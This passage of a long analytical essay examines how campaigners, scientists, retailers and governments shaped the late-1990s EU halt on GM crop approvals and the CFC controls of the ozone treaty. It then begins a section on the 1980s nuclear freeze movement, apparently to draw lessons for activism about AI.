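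Governments' positions broadly followed public opinion. Four of the five countries with the most hostile publics signed the statement, and none of the five with the least hostile publics did. The level of opposition seems to have mattered more than how much it had risen, since Belgium and Britain did not sign despite large rises, while Denmark signed after a small one.

The trigger events cannot explain the whole shift. Gaskell and colleagues also publish an index of optimism about biotechnology in general, which is positive when optimists outnumber pessimists. In Britain the index was 53 in 1991, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the fall came before Dolly and Pusztai. In France it hardly moved between 1993 and 1996, then dropped from 46 to 25.

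### The supermarkets

Campaigners turned this unease into pressure on shops. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and ran press campaigns against supermarkets that sold GM food. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand goods. Most other large European chains and food manufacturers followed, many in the spring of 1999.

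Schurman and Munro's book, as Mohorčich summarises it, explains why the retailers gave way so quickly. Two decades of mergers had left a few large chains that competed hard with one another, often on the quality of their food. They were "both very powerful and very vulnerable", since any chain that kept GM ingredients risked losing customers to a rival that had dropped them. Retailers could also demand non-GM ingredients from their processors, who passed the demand on to traders and farmers until seed companies lost their market. Even farmers outside the EU avoided GM seed because European buyers might reject the harvest. The retailers could buy ordinary soya and maize elsewhere, and they had come to see Monsanto as an arrogant partner.

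Poor sales did not force British supermarkets to drop GM food. In the summer of 1996 the British company Zeneca sold a tomato paste with the words "genetically altered" on the tin, and it outsold its competitors. Nettleton (1999), a defender of GM food, complained that the supermarket chain Sainsbury's gave up GM products after reporting brisk sales of the labelled paste. Shoppers may have changed their minds by the time Sainsbury's acted, but Gaskell concluded that the British chains dropped GM food less for safety reasons than to protect their competitive position.

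Their withdrawal then alarmed people further. Participants in Gaskell's focus groups took it as proof that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

Activists demanded the restrictions on genetically modified food, but a small number of executives imposed them because of what they expected shoppers to do. One of those executives, the head of the supermarket chain Iceland, was already an elite ally of the campaign. *The GMO Battle*, an essay by a declared opponent of green thinking, described the result in many countries as "de facto consumer bans", which gives shoppers too much credit.

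### How five governments stopped approvals

Under the 1990 directive, an application to sell a GM crop could pass through five stages.

1. The company applied to the authority of one member state, which assessed the crop and sent a favourable file to the European Commission.
2. The other governments had 60 days to object. If none did, the company could sell the crop throughout the EU.
3. If any government objected, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of national officials, who could approve it only by a qualified majority.
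4. If the committee did not approve it, the decision went to ministers, who needed the same majority.
5. If the ministers had not acted after three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt its own proposal.

A qualified majority was 62 votes out of 87, with larger countries holding more votes. Denmark had 3, Greece 5, France 10, Italy 10 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30, so the other ten governments had only 57. But because of the fifth stage, a blocking minority could not stop an approval if the Commission was determined to grant it.

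In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize that most governments had declined to support. Austria and Luxembourg banned the crop within about two months, using a clause that let a country restrict an approved product if it had reason to suspect a risk. The EU's scientific committees saw no grounds for the bans, but the Commission could not gather enough votes to overturn them. Expert advice therefore cannot explain why the bans stayed in force. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and patents on life. The petition came too late to have caused the Austrian ban, but it made it harder for the government to lift the ban.

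Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also worked through the approval procedure, supplying scientific papers and sympathetic scientists to cautious governments, including those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. Those governments then objected to applications or asked for more data. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' files were "really quite sketchy" and easy to criticise. By 1998 the volume of requests had brought approvals almost to a standstill.

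In May 1999 a Greek deputy minister wrote to his colleagues proposing that they approve no new crops until they had revised the directive, according to European Sources Online. The environment ministers met for more than 20 hours in June and rejected a formal moratorium, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). France wanted wording that would protect governments from a legal challenge. The *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999) then called for rules on labelling and tracing GM products and for the suspension of new authorisations in the meantime. Seven other countries, including Germany and Austria, signed a milder promise of caution. Britain's environment minister told Parliament that Britain did not support a suspension (Hansard, 1999).

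The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the effect would be "a de facto moratorium", although ministers could not call it that for legal reasons, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

The Commission opposed a general suspension, but it did not use its power to force approvals through. This made it a veto point, a stage at which one actor can block a decision. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals.

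BioCentury noted in June 1999 that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. The halt therefore began fourteen months before the five governments announced it, and also before Pusztai's broadcast and before most supermarkets followed Iceland. Contrary to the usual account, none of these events can have started it, though they may well have turned a procedural delay into an open policy. The earlier national bans and the objections that campaigners helped to prepare are more likely causes.

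### The United States and New Zealand

American activists started several years before the Europeans and shared ideas with them, but achieved far less. By about 2000, GM seed accounted for more than half of American soya, a quarter of maize and over 70% of cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Institute for Social Ecology, which sided with the activists, admitted that there had been only a few high-profile public actions in the United States.

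The activists' successes followed the European pattern. Restaurant and catering chains told farmers they feared campaigns over GM french fries, and the GM potato disappeared from the market. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz gave up GM ingredients in 1999. Activists also helped keep GM wheat out of American fields. They did best where a company sold a recognisable food under its own name, and had little effect on soya and maize that ended up as oil, syrup or animal feed.

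Several differences could explain the gap. American retailers had less power over processors than European ones did. The American approval system did not let a group of states block a crop nationwide. Americans also had no mad cow crisis to make them distrust food regulators. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison does show that determined activists and a ready argument were not enough.

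O'Brien (2021), in *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, compares New Zealand with Britain. Both governments favoured GM crops. New Zealand's government introduced a temporary moratorium, held a royal commission in 2000 and 2001, and then extended the restrictions until October 2003. Protesters campaigned to make the moratorium permanent but failed. Large-scale commercial growing still did not follow in either country, which O'Brien credits to campaigns that kept the public's sympathy.

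That conclusion is better supported for Britain, where the government backed away while opposition was still active. In New Zealand the protests collapsed once the moratorium ended, yet farmers still did not plant GM crops on a large scale. The country depends on food exports, and Mohorčich notes that exporting countries feared losing European customers if they grew GM crops. European shops may therefore have done more to keep the crops out of New Zealand than its own protesters.

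### Rival explanations

Protectionism is at best a partial explanation for the EU's halt on approving GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina accused the EU of protecting its own businesses when they took it to the WTO in 2003, and European farmers did not want to compete with cheaper American crops. But the halt covered every pending application, including those from European companies. France was sponsoring several of the applications when it called for the suspension, and the EU's environment commissioner sent Paris a sarcastic letter about it, according to BioWorld. GM soya that the EU had already approved also continued to arrive as animal feed, though a government trying to protect its farmers would have restricted those imports first.

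A general European preference for caution explains even less. The United States regulated many hazards more strictly than Europe did from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. In 2005 Gaskell and colleagues found Europeans about as optimistic as North Americans about computers, biotechnology in general and nanotechnology, and described resistance to GM food as "the exception rather than the rule". Europeans also accepted GM bacteria that make medicines. A continent-wide culture of caution should have affected attitudes to these technologies too, and it should not have changed so much in three years.

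Green parties gave the campaigns elite allies, but their presence in government does not match how countries voted. France and Italy had Green environment ministers and signed the June statement. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg signed it without one. Germany's environment minister, Trittin, was also a Green, but Germany signed only the milder text. A Green minister probably made it easier for France to change course, but elsewhere having one was neither necessary nor sufficient for signing.

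A stronger explanation is that the first GM crops saved farmers money or labour but offered shoppers almost nothing. Gaskell called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of these products, and found that people accepted risks from genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see its use. The *PABE final report*, which drew on focus groups, reached a similar conclusion. Participants took uncertainty for granted and did not demand zero risk, but once officials admitted uncertainty, people asked why anyone needed the product.

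However, American shoppers gained no more from GM crops than Europeans did, and the crops still spread in the United States. The lack of benefit made it easy for European consumers, retailers and politicians to refuse the crops, but it does not explain who got them to do so. The explanations based on interests and public pressure therefore complement each other, since campaigners won quickly because the people they pressed had little to lose by agreeing.

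### How much of it was mass pressure

Harrison followed up the estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* with a detailed study of the GM campaigns to draw lessons for protests against AI. The study is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. A survey of this kind can correct errors in the historical account, but six respondents are too few to measure the size of an effect.

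Harrison divided the events into a shift in opinion in 1996 and 1997, national restrictions from 1997 to 1999, and stricter EU-wide rules from 1999. The study puts most weight on sympathetic politicians, a system that let national governments act alone, and trigger events that organised groups were ready to use. It treats the supermarket campaigns as reinforcing a trend already under way. Harrison found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, but small stunts won wide coverage, as when protesters dressed as superheroes occupied a Monsanto office.

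The estimate that protest raised the chance of the halt by 30 to 50 percentage points covers leaflets, press work and lobbying as well as street demonstrations, because Harrison defines protest broadly enough to include public advocacy. The figure is believable for the whole campaign but would be far too high for demonstrations alone.

The destruction of crops probably contributed little to the halt, at least in Britain. O'Brien counted 50 such events there between 1996 and 2016 and none in New Zealand. Most of the British targets were part of a programme of large field trials that ran from 2000 to 2002. O'Brien's longer study, *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, opens with a raid on 26 July 1999, a month after ministers issued their statement, in which 30 Greenpeace activists cut their way into a trial site. Attacks did make later trials more expensive, and security for one British wheat trial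 cost an extra £180,000.

France offers the best evidence that public pressure changed a government's position. In 1997 it still supported the technology. Two years later, after protests at home and a 19-point rise in public opposition, it wanted approvals suspended. Without France's ten votes, the other four signatories had 20, six short of a blocking minority. The five governments also gave the need to "restore public and market confidence" as one of their reasons. Ministers rarely admit that public opinion influenced them, so this deserves some weight. But France also appointed a Green environment minister in 1997, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to her and how much to the voters.

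Mass opinion mattered mainly because retailers and ministers expected to lose customers or votes if they ignored it. A fairly small number of organised campaigners directed that opinion at specific targets, and people with the power to buy, object or vote turned it into a restriction. Once in place, the halt could continue with less public hostility. By 2002 support for GM food in Britain had recovered from 47% to 63% among people who had made up their minds, but the EU was still not approving new crops.

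## The case that interests decide: the ozone treaty, 1974–1990

European retailers and ministers turned against GM crops partly because they had little to lose by refusing them. The ozone treaty is the best evidence for a stronger claim, that companies and governments accept limits when the limits serve their interests. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, fought restrictions in 1975 but supported them in 1986. By then it earned little from CFCs and hoped to earn more from their replacements. The US government pressed for deep cuts, and its economists calculated that the benefits to Americans far exceeded the cost.

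### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. That stability also keeps them from breaking down near the ground. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to those CFCs and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

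The gases drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). A stray oxygen atom then takes the captured one away, and the chlorine is free to attack more ozone:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A single chlorine atom can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that harms living things, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and probably damage crops and wildlife.

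In the 1970s nobody could confirm by measurement that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. Scientists estimated that CFCs had destroyed about 0.5% of it, while natural changes could raise or lower ozone by 5%, according to the magazine Resources. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, the eventual loss would be about 7%, but could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

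### What DuPont stood to gain

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that the company's pursuit of its economic interests did much to shape the treaty, along with the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

DuPont's CFC business had been weak for years. American demand for CFC sprays fell after 1974 and left manufacturers with too much capacity. For more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts.

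The company also had a head start on substitutes. It spent about $70 million researching them in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. Manufacturers later expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs, which no customer would pay while CFCs remained on sale.

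A worldwide limit would change this by forcing customers to switch. Most could afford to, since the gas was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Making the new chemicals required sophisticated engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face few competitors.

DuPont also feared rules that applied only in the United States. By Maxwell and Briscoe's account, US producers had already lost about 20% of the global market through the 1978 American ban on CFC sprays, because European firms kept selling to spray makers. In 1986, officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. DuPont's environmental manager, Joe Steed, and the head of the industry's lobby group expected strict domestic rules unless companies acted first. A treaty would be milder and would bind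 the Europeans too. That September the lobby group and then DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on production.

But this explanation doesn't account for the timing. DuPont's margins were already thin by 1980, and its chemists already knew of possible substitutes. If these conditions had been enough, the company would have asked for a treaty then. Instead it dropped the research and helped to organise the lobby against further rules. Its interests explain why it could afford to change sides, but something else must have changed in the mid-1980s to make it do so in 1986.

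### What the American government stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) applies the same argument to governments. He cites EPA's estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, of what the United States would gain by cutting CFCs on its own and by joining a treaty.

| | No controls | US acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
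| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent, even if it acted alone. It therefore did not face the prisoner's dilemma found in many international problems, in which each country does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. But acting alone would only delay the loss of ozone, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. A treaty would more than double the benefit at the same cost.

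EPA wanted strong controls, so it had a reason to produce favourable numbers. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had no such reason and had started out sceptical of regulation. Yet in a memo of 15 May, *Ozone Background Paper*, council member Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer. Moore valued these lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion.

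Countries' positions also matched their interests. Britain, France and Italy led the resistance to deep cuts. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The United States, which had already banned CFC sprays, began in 1983 by asking other countries to do the same. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) describes the treaty as a way to impose on the world a level of protection that Americans already had.

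Daniel Magraw, commenting on the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. His objection weakens Sunstein's argument only a little, because Sunstein needs to show only that officials believed the numbers.

Timing is a more serious problem for the claim that the economists' study produced the American position. By February 1987, three months before Moore's memo, the State Department and EPA were already calling for a 95% reduction. The study helped them defend a policy they had already chosen.

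The figures also depended on scientists. Moore took the number of deaths from EPA's risk assessment, which relied on computer models of the atmosphere. Without those models, no official could have known that the United States had trillions of dollars at stake in a treaty.

### The experts inside government

This dependence on scientists is central to Haas's explanation in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Drawing on official files and more than 35 interviews, Haas concluded that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials had shaped the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals and took over some decision-making channels. He thought their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because other governments and firms then had to adapt.

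UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas had in mind, including Molina and Rowland, Robert Watson of NASA, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. It also lists two US State Department diplomats, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, and Benedick became the chief American negotiator. Members of the network therefore helped to write the American proposals.

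The network also produced evidence accepted by governments on both sides. Starting in 1984, about 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year on a joint assessment of the stratosphere, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) called science "the indispensable element" in the treaty's success. Benedick is a fairly good witness because he was a diplomat giving scientists the main credit, although Haas counted him as a member of the same network.

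Policy also weakened when the scientific case did. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences reduced its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. The drive for new rules faded, and members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned CFC sprays on this evidence. This is consistent with officials following the experts, but Reagan had also taken office in 1981 promising less regulation, so the change in the science was not the only cause.

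British policy is harder to explain this way. Farman and his British colleagues discovered the ozone hole, yet their government kept resisting deep cuts for two more years. Britain also had a large exporter, and the influence of its experts did not outweigh that interest.

### The aerosol boycott and the first bans

The scientists began the public campaign. Molina and Rowland's paper attracted little publicity until September 1974, when they presented it at a national conference of the American Chemical Society. They also held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. There they called for a boycott and a ban of CFC sprays (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The campaign therefore combined elite initiative, in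 publishing the warning, with grassroots pressure, in the boycott.

On 20 November 1974 NRDC petitioned the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban the sprays. The group relied on forecasts such as one by Michael McElroy of Harvard, who expected a 10% loss of ozone within 15 years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

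Manufacturers replied by questioning the science in full-page newspaper advertisements. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. That April, two DuPont representatives attended a Nevada Legislature (1975) hearing on a ban.

NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records two breakthroughs in June 1975. Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in sprays, and Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of sprays, announced that it would stop using them. The company, now SC Johnson, says an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study and not act on "emotion". Other large brands followed and advertised their alternatives, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

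Sales fell well before any federal rule. World use of CFCs had grown by about 10% a year until 1974, but it dropped by about 15% the following year. *Resources* attributed the drop to bad publicity, though the recession of those years may have contributed. The whole drop took place in the United States. Since Americans accounted for about half of world use, their use must have fallen by roughly 30%.

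American aerosol sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). This 41% drop came before the federal ban, which agencies ordered in March 1978 and began to apply that October. Some manufacturers probably switched in 1977 because they knew the ban was coming, but the steep fall of 1975 came more than a year before the agencies proposed the ban.

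Experts had more influence over when the ban came. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected NRDC's petition by three votes to two, because a government task force had advised waiting for the National Academy's report. In that report, published in September 1976, the Academy confirmed the theory and found that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that a two-year delay would do little harm. Federal agencies announced plans for a ban within about a month, and in November the commission granted the petition.

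The agencies therefore waited for the scientists' findings and then ignored their advice on timing. Public pressure and the low cost of a ban are likely reasons for the hurry. EPA estimated that the industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission said consumers might save $58 million to $240 million. Hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs, though they caught fire more easily. People could also replace aerosols with roll-on deodorants or pump sprays.

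Europe had the same scientific reports but largely did not act. When an MP asked for a ban in June 1975, a British minister replied only that the government was studying the matter (Hansard 1975). The public in most European countries was fairly indifferent, and European companies kept selling CFC sprays. Governments took at least some action in Sweden, Canada and the Netherlands, where consumers boycotted the sprays. This pattern suggests that public pressure mattered, though European producers also had closer ties to their governments.

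### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Diplomats began work on a treaty when few people were paying attention. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. It set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex. Scientists and officials had reached this agreement without a popular movement or a dramatic event.

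Two months later, Farman and his colleagues reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower each spring than in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this. Satellites had recorded the loss too, but engineers had programmed the computers to discard readings so far below the model predictions.

The ozone hole was the most important trigger event in the CFC case. People could picture a hole in a protective shield much more easily than a gradual ozone decline of a few per cent. NRDC's David Doniger warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years, and campaigners and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging.

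In hindsight the ozone hole was also a warning shot, because it was visible damage caused by CFCs. But scientists did not establish the cause until after the treaty was signed. During the negotiations, according to Benedick, most of them regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that it was a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one. That seems right for the public and politicians, who did not wait for proof.

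The ozone hole was discovered shortly before DuPont changed its policy in 1986 and may have contributed to the change, but it was not the only new development. CFC use had started to grow again in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. In June 1986 Steed and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, ran the latest models and found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Better science, the frightening discovery of the hole and the threat of regulation all came within about 18 months, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

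Formal talks on limits began in December 1986. The Americans wanted an eventual cut of 95%, while the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted only a freeze. American negotiators once found an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

Opposition within the administration nearly defeated the American position. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, shows that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and the White House budget office tried to weaken that position. One White House aide complained that the administration would be "allied with Germany's Green Party". Secretary of State George Shultz urged the cabinet not to retreat. The State Department warned of lost credibility abroad and a "domestic political backlash". It also warned that if the talks failed, courts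 would probably force EPA to act, which would place new controls on American companies alone.

On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet "have the answers". Six days later he approved every option the State Department and EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". Benedick credited Shultz, and the economists' study probably helped too. DeCanio (2003) found in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant role. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

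On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries got ten extra years. Trade measures put pressure on countries that stayed outside.

### Did public opinion matter in 1987?

In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, the political scientist Roger Pielke argues that governments acted without much public pressure, and that the prospect of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made action possible. In a US poll of December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. Newspapers had also published very little on the subject between 1977 and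 1985.

The poll is good evidence that no mass movement forced Reagan to sign. Few presidents would expect to lose an election over a problem that ranked fourteenth, even if it worried tens of millions of people. The "backlash" the State Department feared was more likely to come from Congress, campaign groups and the press than from voters in general.

The newspaper figures are less convincing, because they start after the boycott and end in the year of the ozone hole. By 1977 consumers had already changed the market, and Sunstein credits public concern with Congress's decision that year to let EPA regulate any substance likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. That power made the threat of American-only rules believable ten years later, when few people were still campaigning.

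Pielke's case for technology has a similar weakness. Substitutes did make the treaty easier to sign, but companies looked for them because scientists and consumers had cast doubt on CFCs. DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, both after the warning of 1974. Falkner reports that the first ozone controversy prompted the big producers to look for alternatives.

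### From a 50% cut to a full phaseout

Within weeks of the signing, scientists flying through the ozone hole found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone. On 15 March 1988 an expert panel that NASA had assembled reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere, by 1.7% to 3% over the year and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. Less than a week later, DuPont's senior managers decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

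One DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be true, but the company had settled that question in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not require any particular policy, and most companies that used CFCs still insisted that the Protocol was strict enough. The scientific findings led DuPont to act in March 1988, but the company had disputed the warnings of 1975, and its commercial plans explain why it did not dispute the new findings as well.

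European consumers now turned against CFC sprays, as Americans had thirteen years earlier, and in Britain Friends of the Earth led a boycott. Spray makers across Europe had hoped that chemical companies would sell them a near-identical replacement for CFCs, but firms such as Johnson Wax began advertising "ozone friendly" products. Their competitors then switched to hydrocarbons, and the industry agreed to cut its use of CFCs by 90% by the end of 1990. A similar fear of losing customers to a rival later led British supermarkets to drop GM food.

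The British government changed its position too. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took up environmental issues in the autumn of 1988, after government scientists had reviewed the evidence and a House of Lords committee had examined the Protocol. ICI, which had resisted controls for years, by then saw a market in substitutes. Scientists, shoppers and industry were all pushing in the same direction, so the reversal cannot be credited to any one of them alone.

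In West Germany the order of events is clearer. Greenpeace began to campaign against Hoechst, the country's largest CFC producer, in late 1987. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, the company accepted an eventual phaseout, and in April 1989 it set a date of 1995. Greenpeace's best-known protest, in which activists climbed cranes at the Hoechst works in Frankfurt, came that summer, too late to have caused either decision. CFCs made up only 0.5% of Hoechst's revenue, so even moderate bad publicity was a good reason to stop making them.

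Consumer pressure had little direct effect on uses that shoppers could not see. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that they at first called essential, but they quickly developed other methods, and world consumption of that gas fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved more slowly, and their use of ozone-depleting gases rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Without binding limits, campaigns against sprays would have done little to reduce these uses.

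In March 1989 the European Community agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and the next day President George Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided safe substitutes were available. The parties to the Protocol made the phase-out a treaty commitment in London in June 1990 and agreed to create a fund for developing countries.

### Which explanation fits which phase

Many accounts credit several groups at once. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), for example, credits scientists, policymakers, citizens and corporate leaders. Maxwell and Briscoe go further and call political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all necessary. One case cannot prove that, but the order of events shows where each mattered most. It helps to separate the domestic politics of the 1970s from the international politics of the 1980s,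 as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* does.

Public pressure best explains the American market's turn away from CFC sprays between 1974 and 1977. Scientists started the shift and cheap alternatives made it easy, but shoppers and a few companies acted before federal regulators did. Harrison's estimate that protest added 5 to 25 percentage points to the chance of national bans is reasonable, but it leaves out the fall in sales, which public pressure influenced more.

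The network Haas describes best explains why governments were negotiating at all in 1985, and why the United States proposed such deep cuts in 1986. The ozone hole made the talks more urgent. Interests best explain why the American proposal survived, since DuPont no longer fought it and the economists' figures helped its defenders in the cabinet. After 1987, new findings largely set the pace of the phaseout, and companies were willing to follow it because they could profit from selling substitutes. Boycotts sped up the move away from CFCs in European sprays.

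The boycott had partly shaped the companies' interests by 1986. DuPont and ICI made the same chemicals and read the same research. But DuPont had lost much of its spray market in the 1970s and spent heavily on substitutes, and its government had regulated it while its rivals went unregulated. ICI still had its spray customers and a government that defended it, and it opposed deep cuts until the treaty was signed. The two firms also differed in their management and technical strengths, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that without the campaigns of the 1970s, DuPont would have had more to lose from a treaty and less to gain.

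## Whether mass protest changed nuclear policy: the freeze movement, 1980–1987

On 8 December 1987, less than three months after the Montreal Protocol, President Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. No mass movement had pressed Reagan to act on ozone, but his nuclear weapons policy had drawn one of the largest protest campaigns in American history. That campaign was a harder test of public pressure than the one against GM crops, because Reagan's government thought new nuclear weapons were vital to national security. The campaign never won a freeze, and historians disagree about whether it achieved anything else.

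### A demand that fitted on a ballot paper

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. That December, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt that applied to both countries, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In April 1980 she and three of the groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

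The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, written while the debate was under way, explains what each part of the freeze would do. Engineers can't make significant advances without tests, so a test ban would stop new designs. A production ban would keep either side from stockpiling weapons it could deploy quickly if the agreement collapsed. Both countries could maintain the weapons they already had until they negotiated reductions. Forsberg worried most about the next generation of missiles, which would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground. A government that expected to lose its missiles might fire first in a crisis.

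The plan assumed that the two arsenals were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads overall, many of them on submarines and bombers. Freeze supporters called this parity. Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would make it permanent.

Forsberg said the proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. A town meeting could debate it in an evening without studying missile counts, and peace groups could point to the word "mutual" when accused of wanting America to disarm alone.

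But the proposal's simplicity also left it vague. The campaign had no authoritative detailed text, so politicians could support a freeze and mean different things by it. For example, supporters gave several different answers about what to do with the many military aircraft that can carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Some critics who liked the aim expected the details to take years to negotiate.

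The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the freeze, published *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* the day after the November 1982 referendums. It argued that many voters had used a yes-or-no question to express a general hope. Polls partly support this. In June 1981, when the campaign was still little known outside peace groups, 72% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons (Santese, *The SDI*, 2023). Forsberg and her colleagues therefore gave politicians a way to count a majority that already existed.

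### Votes in the towns and in Congress

The freeze movement's first test came in November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a nuclear freeze by 59% to 41%. The freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan won the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

Reagan then helped the movement to grow. In 1981 he proposed to raise military spending from $162 billion to $343 billion a year within five years, according to Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*. That October he also said that a limited nuclear war was possible. Support for the freeze peaked over the next two years:

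- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for it.
- On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen.
- Campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.
- In the autumn of 1982 the freeze won referendums in nine of ten states, losing only in Arizona. About 11.6 million people voted for it and 7.9 million against.
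- In 1983 five polls found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

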